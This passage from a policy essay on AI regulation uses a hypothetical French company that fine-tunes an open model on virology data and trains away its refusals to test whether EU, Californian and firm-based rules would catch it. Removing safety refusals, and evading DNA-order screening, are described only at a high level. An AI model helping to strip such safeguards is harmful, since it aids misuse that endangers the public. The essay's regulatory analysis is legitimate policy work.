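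When Amodei called for outside evaluators in September, Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of Amodei's package of proposals into law a year earlier.

### A small company with a biology model

Suppose a company in Lyon with 15 employees downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it on two billion tokens of virology papers and laboratory instructions. Its customers, who are researchers, complained that the original model refused legitimate questions about dangerous viruses, so the company also trains it to stop refusing. It sells access for €200 a month, and one customer wants to make a virus that spreads easily and kills people.

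Under the EU's model rules, the fine-tuning takes about 6 × 104 billion × 2 billion, or 1.2×10^21, operations. If the company does not know K3's training compute and cannot estimate it, its limit is 3.3×10^24 operations, more than 2,600 times as much. The company would normally not become the provider of a new model and would have no duty to test for biological risks. Its service is an AI system, but a research assistant for biologists is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses don't apply yet.

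Moonshot would still be responsible for K3 itself, assuming the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission set the limit for modifiers at the point where it thinks the original provider can no longer foresee a change's effect on risk, which implies that Moonshot should consider smaller changes like this one before release. That is sensible, because fine-tuning for biology is easy to predict. But Moonshot is in Beijing, and although the Commission could fine it and order K3 off the European market, the Lyon company would still have its copy.

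Under rules on use, the customer is the offender, and authorities may act only after people have fallen ill. Howard's other measures could work sooner. The customer probably needs synthetic DNA to make the virus, and a supplier required to screen orders could recognise a dangerous sequence and refuse to sell it. Screening fails if the customer finds a supplier that doesn't do it, or owns a machine that can print DNA without it.

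A rule on firms would not cover the Lyon company, which spends far less than $1 billion. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal would also exclude it because of its size. Either could require a larger American developer to test for biological risks before publishing an open model, but Moonshot might be outside their reach or below their thresholds.

| Approach | Who has to act | When | How the customer could still succeed |
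|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Moonshot | Before and after K3's release | Moonshot ignores the rules, or underestimates what fine-tuning can add |
| Use | The customer and the DNA supplier | When the customer orders materials | The customer finds a way round the screening |
| Firm | Probably nobody in this case | – | The company is too small |

The company in Lyon knows more about the modified model than anyone else, but none of the three approaches clearly requires it to test the model. The Commission could change that without new legislation, because the test in its guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, with compute used only as an indication. It could announce that anyone who sells a large model after training it on data about dangerous pathogens, or after removing its refusals on that subject, will normally count as a provider. Very few companies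 do either, so the burden would be small. The rule would still miss someone who fine-tunes K3 at home in secret, and the DNA supplier may be the last one able to refuse that person's order.
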